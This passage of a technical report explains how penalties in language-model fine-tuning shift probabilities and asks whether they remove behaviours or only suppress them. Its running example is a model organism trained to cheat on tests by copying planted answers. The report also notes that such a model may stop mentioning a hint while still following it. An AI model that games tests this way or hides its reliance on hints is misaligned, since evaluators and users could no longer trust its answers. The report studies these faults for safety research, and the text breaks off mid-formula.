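# Negative reward penalties in language-model fine-tuning: how they suppress outputs and whether they remove behaviours

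## What a penalty is, and what would count as removing a behaviour

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant and to get rid of unwanted habits, such as flattery, insults or cheating on tests. To get rid of a habit, they can let the model produce answers, score them, and give the bad ones a negative reward, called a penalty. A penalty reverses the direction of the training update, so the model becomes less likely to produce the penalised answer.

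A penalty that works as intended makes the bad answers rarer. It is a separate and harder question whether the model has lost the behaviour or has only stopped showing it under training conditions. The difference matters to anyone who releases a model, because users will write prompts that the developer never tried, and other developers may train the model further.

### From weights to words

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. When a prompt comes in, each layer of the network combines its weights with the numbers it receives from the layer before and passes the results on. These intermediate numbers are the activations, also known as hidden states or representations, and they differ from prompt to prompt. The last layer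 produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens were available, with logits of 2 for "E", 1 for "D" and 0 for "A". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities add up to one, so a token can lose probability only if others gain it. The software then picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

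The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on everything before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Such products shrink fast as responses get longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of less than one in a billion. Training methods therefore work with the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token, and so to each response.

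Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what the trainer wants. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the output through the layers, using the chain rule.

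### A model that copies a planted answer

As a running example, consider a fault from *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, in which He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints. One question is about how to prevent people from worrying about being judged in social-psychology experiments. The correct option is D, but a line above the question attributes the answer E to a senior researcher at MIT. The cheating model starts to reason normally, mentions that the hint points to E, and then answers E. Other prompts hide the hint in a snippet of grading code, a metadata field or a fake system note.

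A model like this is a model organism, which researchers deliberately train to show a known fault so that they can measure attempts to correct it. He and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning on 2,000 questions, 80% of which had a planted wrong answer. Faults that arise by themselves are hard to study because, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out, the ground truth is often unknown and confounding variables are difficult to control. With a model organism, the researchers know what the fault is and which data caused it, and they still have the model from before the fault for comparison.

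That comparison is necessary even for this simple fault. He and colleagues take the questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and define the exploit rate as the share of these on which it switches to the planted option when the hint is there. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the rate was 26.1% before the training in cheating and 70.3% after it. An ordinary model follows many planted hints without special training, so a model that "never had the behaviour" would not score zero here.

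A model organism's fault comes from a short, artificial bout of training, so it may be represented differently in the model from a habit that formed over months of ordinary development. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites research in which interpretability results (findings about a model's internal workings) depended strongly and unpredictably on the organism's training recipe. A result from one organism is therefore fairly weak evidence about faults in general.

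### Four training signals

The most direct way to discourage the cheating is to give it a negative reward in reinforcement learning. He and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. The model produced four responses to every question with a hint. A response received +1 for the true option, −1 for the planted one and −0.2 for anything else. A simple program can assign these rewards by checking the answer's letter, whereas in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the rewards come from human judgements of the responses.

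GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's spread. The result is the advantage, and its sign determines whether the response becomes more or less likely. If three responses copy E and one gives D, the average is −0.5, so the copies have negative advantages and D has a positive one. If all four copy E, they are all penalised, but every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't change the model. If three copy E and the fourth picks another wrong letter, the average is −0.8, and training makes that other letter more likely because its reward, though negative, is above average. A penalty therefore does not always make a response less likely, even within a single method. Trainers often add a KL term as well, which penalises the model's overall drift from a reference model and does not mark any particular answer as bad.

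Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses instead of reward scores. For the cheating model, the preferred response would contain reasoning that leads to D, and the rejected one would give the hinted answer, E. Training widens the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, each measured relative to a reference model, and the rejected response enters the update with a negative sign. He and colleagues did not try DPO on this fault, though their data contain everything needed to form such pairs.

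Gradient ascent unlearning is cruder. The trainer maximises the usual training loss on the text to be unlearned, which directly lowers that text's probability. Here the text is the example responses that taught the model to follow the hint to E. This step doesn't train the model to write anything in particular instead, so He et al. combined it with ordinary training on questions without hints, to preserve normal answering.

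Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no explicit penalty. The trainer supplies good examples and raises their probability. He and colleagues used 1,000 questions that still carried a misleading hint, each paired with honest reasoning and the true answer. The planted answer loses probability here too, but only because softmax probabilities must add up to one.

In the strict sense, then, only the reinforcement learning version involves a penalty, but DPO and gradient ascent also use a negative gradient, an update that lowers the probability of a given output. Unlikelihood training is an early form of the same idea in text generation. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues set out to stop models from repeating themselves. Alongside normal training on human text, they added a loss of −log(1 − p) for each token whose probability p they wanted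 to reduce.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) treats SFT, DPO and GRPO as variations on one update to the log-probability of a response. On this account, they differ mainly in where the responses come from, how much weight each one gets, whether that weight can be negative, and whether it can vary from token to token. Training is on-policy when the current model has just produced the responses, as in GRPO, and off-policy when they come from another source or an earlier model, as in gradient ascent on stored text.

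These signals differ enough that a finding about one may not hold for another. Yet much of the research relevant to penalties comes from models that never received one. For example, *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction that matters here, between losing an output and losing the internal representation behind it, but its models were trained by SFT with no explicit penalty. The following sections therefore label each study with its training signal.

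### Why a low rate is not enough

After correction, two versions of the cheating model could both copy the planted answer on 2% of the test questions but have learned different things. One might no longer give weight to hints about the answer, while the other disregards only hints in the four formats used in training. Tests that use those formats can't distinguish the two, because the score records only what the model wrote. Many different settings of the weights can produce the same outputs on a limited set of prompts and different outputs elsewhere. Testing on new questions does not help much if the hints stay the same. He and colleagues tested on 200 questions that the model had not seen in training, but their hints used the same four formats.

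A model can also have a low exploit rate because it has stopped answering properly, and so copies few planted answers. After gradient ascent, one small model in the same study had an exploit rate of 0.6% but got only 0.7% of the hinted questions right.

A behaviour is suppressed if it has become rarer on the prompts tested but can return under other prompts or after a little further training. It is removed if the model behaves, under all available tests, like one that never had it. A finding of removal is always provisional, because a better test may later reveal the behaviour.

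The easiest test is to change the prompt without changing the weights. A tester might put the hint in a footnote, attribute it to the user's teacher, or place the question late in a long conversation. To test factual knowledge, the tester can ask different questions about the same fact. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) uses such questions to tell real unlearning from obfuscation, in which training adds wrong or irrelevant information and leaves the old knowledge in place. If the behaviour comes back, it was suppressed rather than removed, but if it doesn't, it may still appear under prompts the tester hasn't tried.

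Inspecting a model's internals depends somewhat less on prompts, because it examines the activations as well as the words. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to do this. It divides the model into a backbone, which builds the hidden representations, and a decoder, which turns them into output. Changes to the decoder can leave very little information about a concept in the output, while the information in the hidden representations depends only on the backbone. This proves that a model can retain knowledge internally that does not appear in its output. Only measurement can establish whether a particular kind of training leaves the backbone unchanged.

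Removal is harder to check for a behaviour than for a fact. Even a perfectly honest model has to read the hint to understand the prompt, so its activations will probably contain the information that somebody recommended E, and finding it there proves nothing about whether the behaviour was removed. The inspector has to find the mechanism that used to lead from the hint to the answer, and then show that it could still do so. Finding the mechanism alone is evidence against removal, but it doesn't show that the behaviour can return.

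Further training is the most intrusive test. He and colleagues trained the corrected models on more examples of the fault and, separately, on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The return of a suppressed behaviour after further training is called reactivation. When the training is unrelated to the fault, reactivation is strong evidence that the behaviour was still available. Training on the fault itself is harder to interpret, since enough of it would teach any model to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence unless the corrected model is compared with one that never had the fault. If the corrected model learns the fault much faster, something of it was probably left over.

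Researchers disagree about which of these tests should count. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes an ability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it, and as erased if none can. Unlearning methods count as erasure under this rule, even though the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, use a much stricter standard. They distinguish true forgetting from behavioural suppression and from weakened internal representations. To count as true forgetting, the result must be equivalent to a model retrained without the unwanted data.

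What should count as removal depends partly on who might try to bring the behaviour back. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression sufficient in standard conditions against someone who can only send prompts to try to extract copyrighted text, but they require true forgetting for hazardous knowledge. Testing only with prompts seems reasonable for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but it is too lenient for a model whose weights anyone can download and train. In this report, a behaviour that returns after a little fine-tuning counts as suppressed, not removed.

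## How a negative reward changes output probabilities

Training with a penalty consists of many small updates. Each update raises or lowers the probability of a response the model has produced, by an amount that depends on the reward. This is easiest to follow in the logits, because the update has an exact form there for any network design.

### The update on the logits

In reinforcement learning the trainer wants to raise the expected reward J, which sums over all possible responses y to a prompt:

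J = Σ P(y) × R(y)

There are far too many responses to compute this sum, but a trainer can estimate its gradient from samples. The gradient of P(y) equals P(y) times the gradient of log P(y), so

∇J = Σ P(y) × R(y) × ∇log P(y)

The gradient of the expected reward is the average of R(y) × ∇log P(y) over responses drawn from the model. The trainer samples responses, multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by its reward, and moves the model's weights in the direction of the average. In practice, the advantage usually replaces the reward.

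The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so it is enough to look at one token. Call the sampled token s. Under the softmax, its log-probability is zₛ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Raising the logit of some token v raises zₛ only if v is s, and it raises the logarithm of the sum at the rate pᵥ. A step with learning rate η therefore changes the logit of v by

Δzᵥ = η × advantage × (1[v = s] − pᵥ)

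where 1[v = s] is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other token. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives this for any softmax policy, and *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) contains a proof for the next token of a language model.

When the advantage is negative, the logit of the sampled token falls in proportion to 1 − pₛ, and every other logit rises in proportion to that token's own probability. The changes add up to zero. In the earlier example, "E" had a probability of 67%, "D" 24% and "A" 9%. Suppose the model draws "E" and the advantage is −1. With a learning rate of 1, which is far too large for real training but makes the shift easy to see, the logit of "E" falls by 0.33, while the logits of "D" and "A" rise by 0.24 and 0.09. The new probabilities are 54%, 35% and 11%. Both alternatives gain here, but a token can lose probability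 even when its logit rises. The likeliest alternative gets the largest increase, as *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows for GRPO, and can take probability from the rest.

The factor 1 − pₛ makes the update small when pₛ is close to 1. With only two possible answers, the same step that would lower a bad answer's probability from 50% to 27% would lower a probability of 99% by only about 0.02 percentage points. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, regard this as a safeguard because a wrong answer also contains ordinary grammar. The model predicts that grammar with near certainty, so the penalty hardly affects it. For the same reason, the penalty hardly affects bad behaviour that has become nearly certain.

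Zhu and colleagues differentiate the probability rather than its logarithm, so in their formula the push on the sampled token is proportional to p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p. Averaging over samples adds the same factor of p to the logarithmic version, because the model draws the token with probability p. The average push is therefore greatest when p is 50% and shrinks as p approaches 0% or 100%. Zhu and colleagues consider it a strength that updates stop once the model consistently avoids a mistake, because this prevents overfitting. This is less reassuring if the goal is to remove a behaviour, because on-policy training stops acting on the behaviour once it no longer appears in the samples, even if something in the model still supports it.

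The change described above is the intended one. The actual change will differ because the optimiser can only adjust the weights, which all tokens and prompts share.

### From penalty to advantage

If the trainer used raw rewards, a penalty of −5 would produce an update five times as large as a penalty of −1. Most methods first subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model would have got anyway. The result estimates the advantage, which *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes as the additional reward from choosing a token instead of following the model's own distribution.

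Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled token leaves the average update unchanged. Averaged over the model's own samples, 1[v = s] is pᵥ, so the bracket in the logit update averages to zero, and so does the baseline times the bracket. The baseline is used to make the estimate less noisy, but it also makes the sign of a reward meaningless on its own. Giving −1 to bad responses and 0 to the others produces the same advantages as giving 0 to bad responses and +1 to the others, so penalising bad responses has the same training effect as withholding a reward from them.

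Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method on which GRPO builds, gets its baseline from a value function, typically a second model about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, replaced the value function with the group's average reward, taken over 64 responses in its experiments. Written as a formula, the advantage of response i is

advantageᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

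and every token in the response gets this same value.

### Eight responses, two of them bad

Suppose the cheating model answers one question eight times. Six responses give the correct option, D, and two copy the planted answer, E. With rewards of +1 for correct responses and −1 for copied ones, the mean reward is 0.5, so each correct response is 0.5 above the mean and each copied one is 1.5 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, 0.866, gives advantages of 0.577 for each correct response and −1.732 for each copied one.

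Now make the penalty five times as harsh. With rewards of +1 and −5 the mean is −0.5, the deviations are 1.5 and −4.5, and the standard deviation is 2.598. The advantages are again 0.577 and −1.732. This is no accident of the numbers. When k responses out of G are bad and there are only two reward values, the normalised advantages are

good: √(k / (G − k))  bad: −√((G − k) / k)

The rewards have dropped out of the formula. Only the number of bad responses matters:

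| Bad responses out of eight | Advantage of each good response | Advantage of each bad response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | −2.646 |
| 2 | 0.577 | −1.732 |
| 4 | 1.000 | −1.000 |
| 7 | 2.646 | −0.378 |
| 8 | none in the group | 0 |

The exact values depend on how the software computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by seven instead of eight would give 0.540 and −1.620 for two bad responses. The penalty value still cancels, so a developer who raises the penalty from −1 to −5 in such a setup and sees no effect has learned nothing about how hard the behaviour is to remove.

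The cancellation disappears if the trainer subtracts the mean but skips the division, which is how *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026) defines the GRPO advantage. The harsher penalty then moves the bad responses' advantage from −1.5 to −4.5 and the good responses' from 0.5 to 1.5, so the group's whole update triples and the balance within it stays the same. The harsher penalty therefore acts like a higher learning rate for prompts on which the model sometimes misbehaves.

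When there are three reward values, a larger penalty for one kind of response can make training reinforce another kind that it would otherwise suppress. He et al., for example, gave −0.2 to wrong answers other than the planted one. Suppose a group has five correct responses, one answer that is wrong for some other reason, and two copies of the hint. Under their rewards, the normalised advantages are 0.75 for the correct responses, −0.63 for the other wrong answer and −1.55 for the copies. If the penalty for copying were −5, they would be 0.65, 0.18 and −1.71. The copies' advantage changes little, but the other wrong answer now has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. This happens because the harsher penalty lowers the group's mean reward below the −0.2 that the other wrong answer receives.

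### What happens to the acceptable responses

Many developers would give 0 to acceptable responses and −1 to bad ones. With two bad responses out of eight, the mean reward is −0.25, and the normalised advantages are again 0.577 for the acceptable responses and −1.732 for the bad ones. The update therefore makes the six acceptable responses more likely even though their reward was 0, which is one way penalty training retains acceptable responses.

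Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update, so over very many samples, GRPO and raw rewards would push in the same direction on a given prompt. In a single batch, they differ considerably. Suppose two of eight responses are bad and receive a reward of −1, while the other six receive 0. With raw rewards, only the bad responses enter the update, and the good ones gain only the probability that the softmax shifts to them. If all eight responses open with the same sentence, both bad responses push that sentence down and nothing pushes it up. In GRPO, the advantages in a group add up to zero (6 × 0.577 − 2 × 1.732), so the shared opening gets no net push. The cancellation is exact only if the responses are equally long, because the standard formula divides each response's contribution by its length.

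Wording that only some of the responses share is less protected from the penalty. Liu and Chen point out that a negative advantage also discourages sound steps before the mistake, since every token in the response gets the same advantage. If the cheating model reasons correctly for three sentences and then copies E, the penalty also applies to those three sentences. Other samples may correct this, but only if they use similar wording and score well. PPO is less prone to this problem because its value function can estimate a separate advantage for each token. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which would let a trainer penalise the step that appeals to the hint, if that step can be identified.

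### When all eight are bad

If all eight responses copy the planted answer, every advantage is zero, a problem called zero-variance collapse. A harsher penalty doesn't help, since eight rewards of −5 have a mean of −5. Skipping the division by the standard deviation doesn't help either, because the deviations from the mean are already zero.

How often it happens depends on the rate of the behaviour and the size of the group. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the probability that a group contains both kinds of response. If the model misbehaves on a given prompt with probability q, and the group has N responses, it is

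1 − qᴺ − (1 − q)ᴺ

If q is the probability of a bad response, a group of eight responses has a chance of over 99% of being mixed, meaning it contains both good and bad responses, when q is one half. The chance falls to 34% when q is 95% and about 8% when q is 99%. It is also about 8% when q is 1%, because most groups then contain no bad response to penalise. Larger groups are more likely to be mixed at both extremes. With 64 responses and q at 99%, nearly half the groups are mixed. A behaviour that the model shows every time on some prompts will persist on those prompts after penalty training, unless training on other prompts weakens it.

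The collapse happens only when the rewards are identical, and bad responses can differ in how bad they are. *RLP* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning during pretraining, gives an example of four sampled thoughts that all harm the model's predictions. Their rewards are −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3, and each starts with a probability of 25%. After one update, the probabilities are 21%, 24%, 26% and 29%. Training has a signal again, but it favours the least bad output. This helps a developer who wants none of the four only if better responses turn up later.

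A trainer can also drop the baseline, as Zhu and colleagues did in their experiments with penalties alone, where every response in the update has a reward of −1. They switched off the normalisation in their software because it would have set every advantage to zero. Their models therefore received raw penalties, unlike models trained using GRPO with the same rewards.

### Clipping

Sampling responses is expensive, so trainers often take several steps on one batch. Meanwhile the current model drifts away from the older model that produced the responses. PPO and GRPO keep track of this with a ratio for each token:

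r = current probability / probability when sampled

Methods that use PPO's clipped objective maximise the smaller of r × advantage and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage. Here r is the new policy's probability of an output divided by the old policy's, and clip keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for ε.

For a token with a negative advantage, the push from a sample ends once r falls below 1 − ε. With ε at 0.2, this happens when the token has lost more than a fifth of its probability. The step that took "E" from 67% to 54% had a ratio of 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold. Clipping slows the fall in probability but doesn't limit the total, since the next batch starts from the new probability. Ten batches that each cut a token's probability by a fifth would leave about a tenth of it. The probability can also fall past the threshold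 within a batch, because updates on other tokens change the same weights. Clipping has no effect if the trainer takes only one step per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, because r is still 1 when the step begins.

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) argues that the model learns more slowly from its mistakes because the lower limit discards gradients from bad responses that fall below it. The paper proposes keeping a bounded part of those gradients.

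Clipping sets no such limit when a penalised token's ratio rises above 1, which can happen when good responses in the same batch contain the same token. The unclipped expression is then the smaller of the two, so the push against the token grows in proportion to r. If a token's probability was 0.1% when sampled and is 1% now, the penalty pushes on it ten times as hard as it would at a ratio of 1. *AsyncWebRL* (2026), on training web-browsing agents, warns that a single such token can make an arbitrarily large contribution. It addresses this with dual clipping, which caps the contribution at a constant c times the advantage, so a token whose ratio exceeds c contributes no gradient.

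Liu and Chen tested how much this gap matters by training small Qwen3 models on mathematics, with eight responses per problem. They measured the share of problems a model solved at least once in 64 attempts, averaged over three tests. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this share fell from 53.3% to 49.7% under ordinary GRPO and rose to 55.3% under their version, which limits the ratio in both directions for both signs of the advantage. They attribute the fall to oversized updates to useful tokens in failed responses. The evidence for this explanation is thin at this model size, because the entire fall came from one of the three tests and DAPO, a GRPO variant with the same gap, also reached 55.3%.

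### The KL term

PPO usually builds the KL term into the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss, so that it does not enter the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* works out the result for GRPO when there is one step per batch. The number that multiplies ∇log p for a sampled token is

advantage + β × (p_ref / p − 1)

where p_ref is the token's probability under the reference model and β sets the strength of the term. At the start the two models are identical and the second part is zero. As a penalty drives p below p_ref, the second part becomes positive and works against the penalty.

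The two parts balance when p_ref / p equals 1 + |A|/β, where A is the negative advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. With an advantage of −1.732, the parts balance at a ratio of about 44, which for "E" means a fall from 67% to 1.5%. Zhu and colleagues used a β of 0.001 in their GRPO runs, which raises the ratio to over 1,700. These figures cover only the forces on a token from a bad response in such a group, but they show that the usual settings offer little resistance.

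The reference is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, so the KL term helps preserve the model's other abilities. But when training is meant to correct a fault, the reference model has that fault, and the KL term pulls the policy back towards it too. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative version that periodically makes the current model the new reference, which would weaken this pull. Some recent work omits the KL term, including *AgentMath* (2025), which does so to encourage exploration. Omitting it removes the pull towards both the fault and the reference model's acceptable outputs.

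### The four gradients compared

SFT, DPO, gradient ascent and GRPO all multiply ∇log p by a coefficient, so the same logit update covers all of them. SFT has a coefficient of +1 on each token of the example. Gradient ascent has −1 on each token of the unwanted text. GRPO has the advantage, of either sign, plus the KL part if there is one. DPO has a positive coefficient on the preferred response and an equal negative one on the rejected response. Apart from a constant, its size is

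σ(β × [log(p / p_ref) of the rejected response − log(p / p_ref) of the preferred response])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is now DPO's own setting. Before training both logarithms are zero and the coefficient is 0.5.

Here is one step of each on the three-token example, again with a learning rate of 1:

| Training signal | "E" (planted) | "D" (correct) | "A" |
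|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Reinforcement learning, "E" sampled with advantage −1 | 54% | 35% | 11% |
| Gradient ascent on "E" | 54% | 35% | 11% |
| DPO, "D" preferred to "E" | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| SFT on "D" | 36% | 55% | 9% |

SFT suppresses the planted answer, "E", the most, although it has no explicit penalty. An SFT step on "D" lowers the logit of "E" by the probability of "E", which is 0.67, while the direct penalty lowers it by one minus that probability, or 0.33. The order reverses when the bad answer is rare. If "E" had a probability of 1%, an SFT step on "D" would lower the logit of "E" by 0.01, while a penalty would lower it by 0.99 each time "E" came up. SFT is therefore effective against a dominant bad answer but does almost nothing to an occasional one, at least through its direct effect on the logit.

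A single step of gradient ascent has the same effect as a single step of the penalty, but later steps differ. The penalty applies again only if the model produces "E" again, whereas in gradient ascent the trainer supplies the unwanted text however unlikely it has become, and the downward push on its logit grows towards full strength as the probability nears zero. Because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, and the trainer must stop it or balance it with other training. That may be part of the reason one of He and colleagues' small models almost stopped answering correctly. Unlikelihood training avoids this problem because its loss, −log(1 − p), lowers the logit in proportion to p, so the push fades as the token gets rarer.

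DPO does not require the model to repeat the bad answer either, but its coefficient shrinks as the log-probability gap between the two responses widens. With β at 0.1, the coefficient falls from 0.5 to about 0.05 once the gap has grown by 30. At the first token where the responses differ, the pᵥ parts of the two updates cancel, so DPO raises the logit of "D" and lowers that of "E" by equal amounts and leaves that of "A" unchanged. Earlier tokens get no net push in standard DPO, because its loss is not divided by length. Later tokens follow different text in the two responses, so those in the rejected response receive an ordinary negative gradient.

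Giving some tokens more weight than others does not turn SFT into a penalty as long as no weight is negative. Li, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that each example still raises the demonstrated token, lowers its competitors or does nothing. They limit the claim to the example's own part of the loss, because training on other examples changes the same model parameters and can still undo what the model has learned.

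## How the update reaches the weights, and what an "output path" is

Training changes logits only through the weights, which all tokens and prompts share. An output path is a chain of active units and weights that leads from the prompt to an output. People sometimes describe a penalty as pushing down the paths that lead to a bad output, which is partly right. Following the update backwards through one layer shows which part of this description is right.

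### One layer backwards

A unit is one of the numbers that a layer produces. The last layer computes the logit of token v as a weighted sum of the units below it:

zᵥ = Σⱼ wᵥⱼ × hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the activation of unit j and wᵥⱼ is the weight from that unit to token v. The previous section gave the push on each logit, advantage × (1[v = s] − pᵥ). Call this the error δᵥ. If the weight wᵥⱼ rises slightly, zᵥ rises at the rate hⱼ, so by the chain rule the weight changes by

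Δwᵥⱼ = η × δᵥ × hⱼ

Each weight changes by the error at its output times the activation at its input. In the three-token example, where the model drew "E" and the advantage was −1, the errors were −0.33 for "E", 0.24 for "D" and 0.09 for "A". If three units had activations of 1, 0.5 and 0, their weights to "E" would change by −0.33, −0.17 and 0. The third unit was inactive, so it added nothing to the score of "E" and its weights don't change.

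Backpropagation next computes an error for each unit j in the layer below. It adds up wᵥⱼ × δᵥ over all tokens and multiplies the sum by the slope of the unit's activation function. The simplest common function, ReLU, replaces negative inputs with 0. Its slope is 0 for an inactive unit, so the weights leading into that unit don't change either. An active unit with a weight of 2 to "E" and 0 to the other tokens gets an error of about −0.7, so the update makes it less active on this prompt. One with a weight of 2 to "D" instead gets about +0.5 and becomes more active. Backpropagation repeats this step in every layer down to the input.

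### What the path picture gets right and wrong

As the picture suggests, a penalty leaves weights that carried nothing unchanged and turns down units that favoured the bad output, but backpropagation doesn't identify any path as the bad one. The update formula for the last layer doesn't contain the weight's current value. Suppose one unit responds to the planted hint and another to the reasoning that leads to "D", and both have an activation of 1. The penalty lowers both units' weights to "E" by 0.33 and raises both units' weights to "D" by 0.24. It makes everything that was active on this prompt less favourable to "E", without singling out the link from the hint to the answer.

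Paths also overlap heavily. A small network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units has a billion chains between one input number and one output, built from only about two million weights. A weight between the first two hidden layers lies on 1,000 of those chains, so no update can change one chain alone. Good outputs depend on many of the same weights as penalised ones, because the cheating model has to process the question and produce grammatical English whether it copies E or works out D.

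How far a penalty spreads to another prompt depends on this overlap. If the other prompt gives the units activations h′ⱼ, the update to the last layer changes its logits by

Δz′ᵥ = η × δᵥ × Σⱼ (hⱼ × h′ⱼ)

The sum is zero when the two prompts have no active unit in common, and it grows as they share more.

### A two-route example

A hypothetical network has two hidden units and two possible answers, "E", which is planted in the hint, and "D", which is correct. One hidden unit, the code unit, is active only when the hint is in a snippet of grading code, and the other, the note unit, only when it is in a fake system note. Each unit has an activation of 1 when active, a weight of 2 to "E" and a weight of 0 to "D". The model therefore copies the hint with a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 88.1%, on both kinds of prompt.

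Training now penalises "E" on code prompts only, and can change only the weights from the units to the answers. To bring "E" below 1%, its logit minus that of "D" has to fall from 2 to about −4.6. The code unit's weight to "E" drops from 2 to −1.3, and its weight to "D" rises from 0 to 3.3. The note unit was inactive throughout, so its weights to "E" and "D" are still 2 and 0, and the model still copies the hint on note prompts 88.1% of the time. On code prompts, the code unit detects the hint exactly as before, and only its effect on the answer has changed.

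A shared unit alters this. Suppose a third unit is active on both kinds of prompt and starts with weights of 0 to both answers, so that the starting probabilities stay the same. The penalty on code prompts now splits the change of 6.6 equally between the code unit and the shared unit. On note prompts, the shared unit's half takes the gap from 2 to −1.3, and the probability of "E" falls to 21%. If the shared unit is three times as active, it absorbs nine tenths of the change and the suppression carries over almost completely:

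| | "E" on code prompts | "E" on note prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| After the penalty, no shared unit | under 1% | 88.1% |
| After the penalty, shared unit with activation 1 | under 1% | 21% |
| After the penalty, shared unit with activation 3 | under 1% | 1.9% |

The spread can also suppress correct answers. Suppose a prompt has no hint, E is the correct option, and the prompt has its own unit with the same weights of 2 and 0. If the shared unit is also active, with an activation of 1, the same arithmetic shows that the penalty cuts the probability of the right answer from 88.1% to 21%. The penalty alone lowers "E" wherever the shared unit is active, but a trainer can correct this by including such questions in training and rewarding "E" on them.

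This toy example shows why suppression could depend on the prompt, but it is not evidence about large models. Its units switch fully on or off by construction, and its lower layers cannot learn. Large models probably have few routes this separate. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO and found that about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step. Each step combines many responses, so the gradient from a single prompt may still be zero for some weights. Only tests with changed prompts can show how much suppression in real models depends on the prompt.

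### One penalty for every token

For a whole response, the change in a weight is the sum of these products over all the tokens. This includes the harmless tokens in a bad response, which share its negative advantage. Working out which tokens are responsible for the reward or penalty is called credit assignment.

Over many samples, much of the unfair blame cancels, as it did for the opening sentence that all eight responses shared. In a group this small, though, a harmless word may by chance appear in both bad responses and only two good ones. With advantages of −1.732 and 0.577, its total is then −2.3, and the word becomes less likely. More data will average out this kind of accident, but not the blame on a phrase that regularly accompanies the fault without causing it. If the cheating model tends to write "the note mentions" before it copies an answer, the penalty will keep suppressing that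 phrase. This could be a nuisance for a developer, since the model may stop mentioning the hint but still follow it.

Several methods from 2026 use the model's uncertainty to try to distribute the penalty better. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens. Entropy is 0.83 for the three-token example and 0.06 for a choice between two tokens at 99% and 1%. He, Wu and colleagues prove that, given the text so far, the next token can't carry more information about the reward than its entropy. A nearly certain token therefore can't explain much of the difference between success and failure, at least on average.

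To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four restricted versions of GRPO and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Each version updated only the high-entropy or only the low-entropy tokens, from either good or bad responses. Training that penalised high-entropy tokens converged about 1.5 times faster than training that penalised low-entropy ones, and reached a higher average accuracy. The difference was larger for rewarded tokens, where training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps to match the average accuracy of training on high-entropy ones.

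Their method, HAPO, therefore strengthens the update at uncertain tokens and weakens it at confident ones. With their settings, it can change an advantage by at most 10%, so in the group of eight, the advantage of a harmless token in a bad response could only shrink from −1.73 to −1.56.

Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, go in the opposite direction. They consider the update least reliable where the model was uncertain, so in bad responses they multiply the penalty on token t by

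exp(−α × sum of the normalised entropies up to token t)

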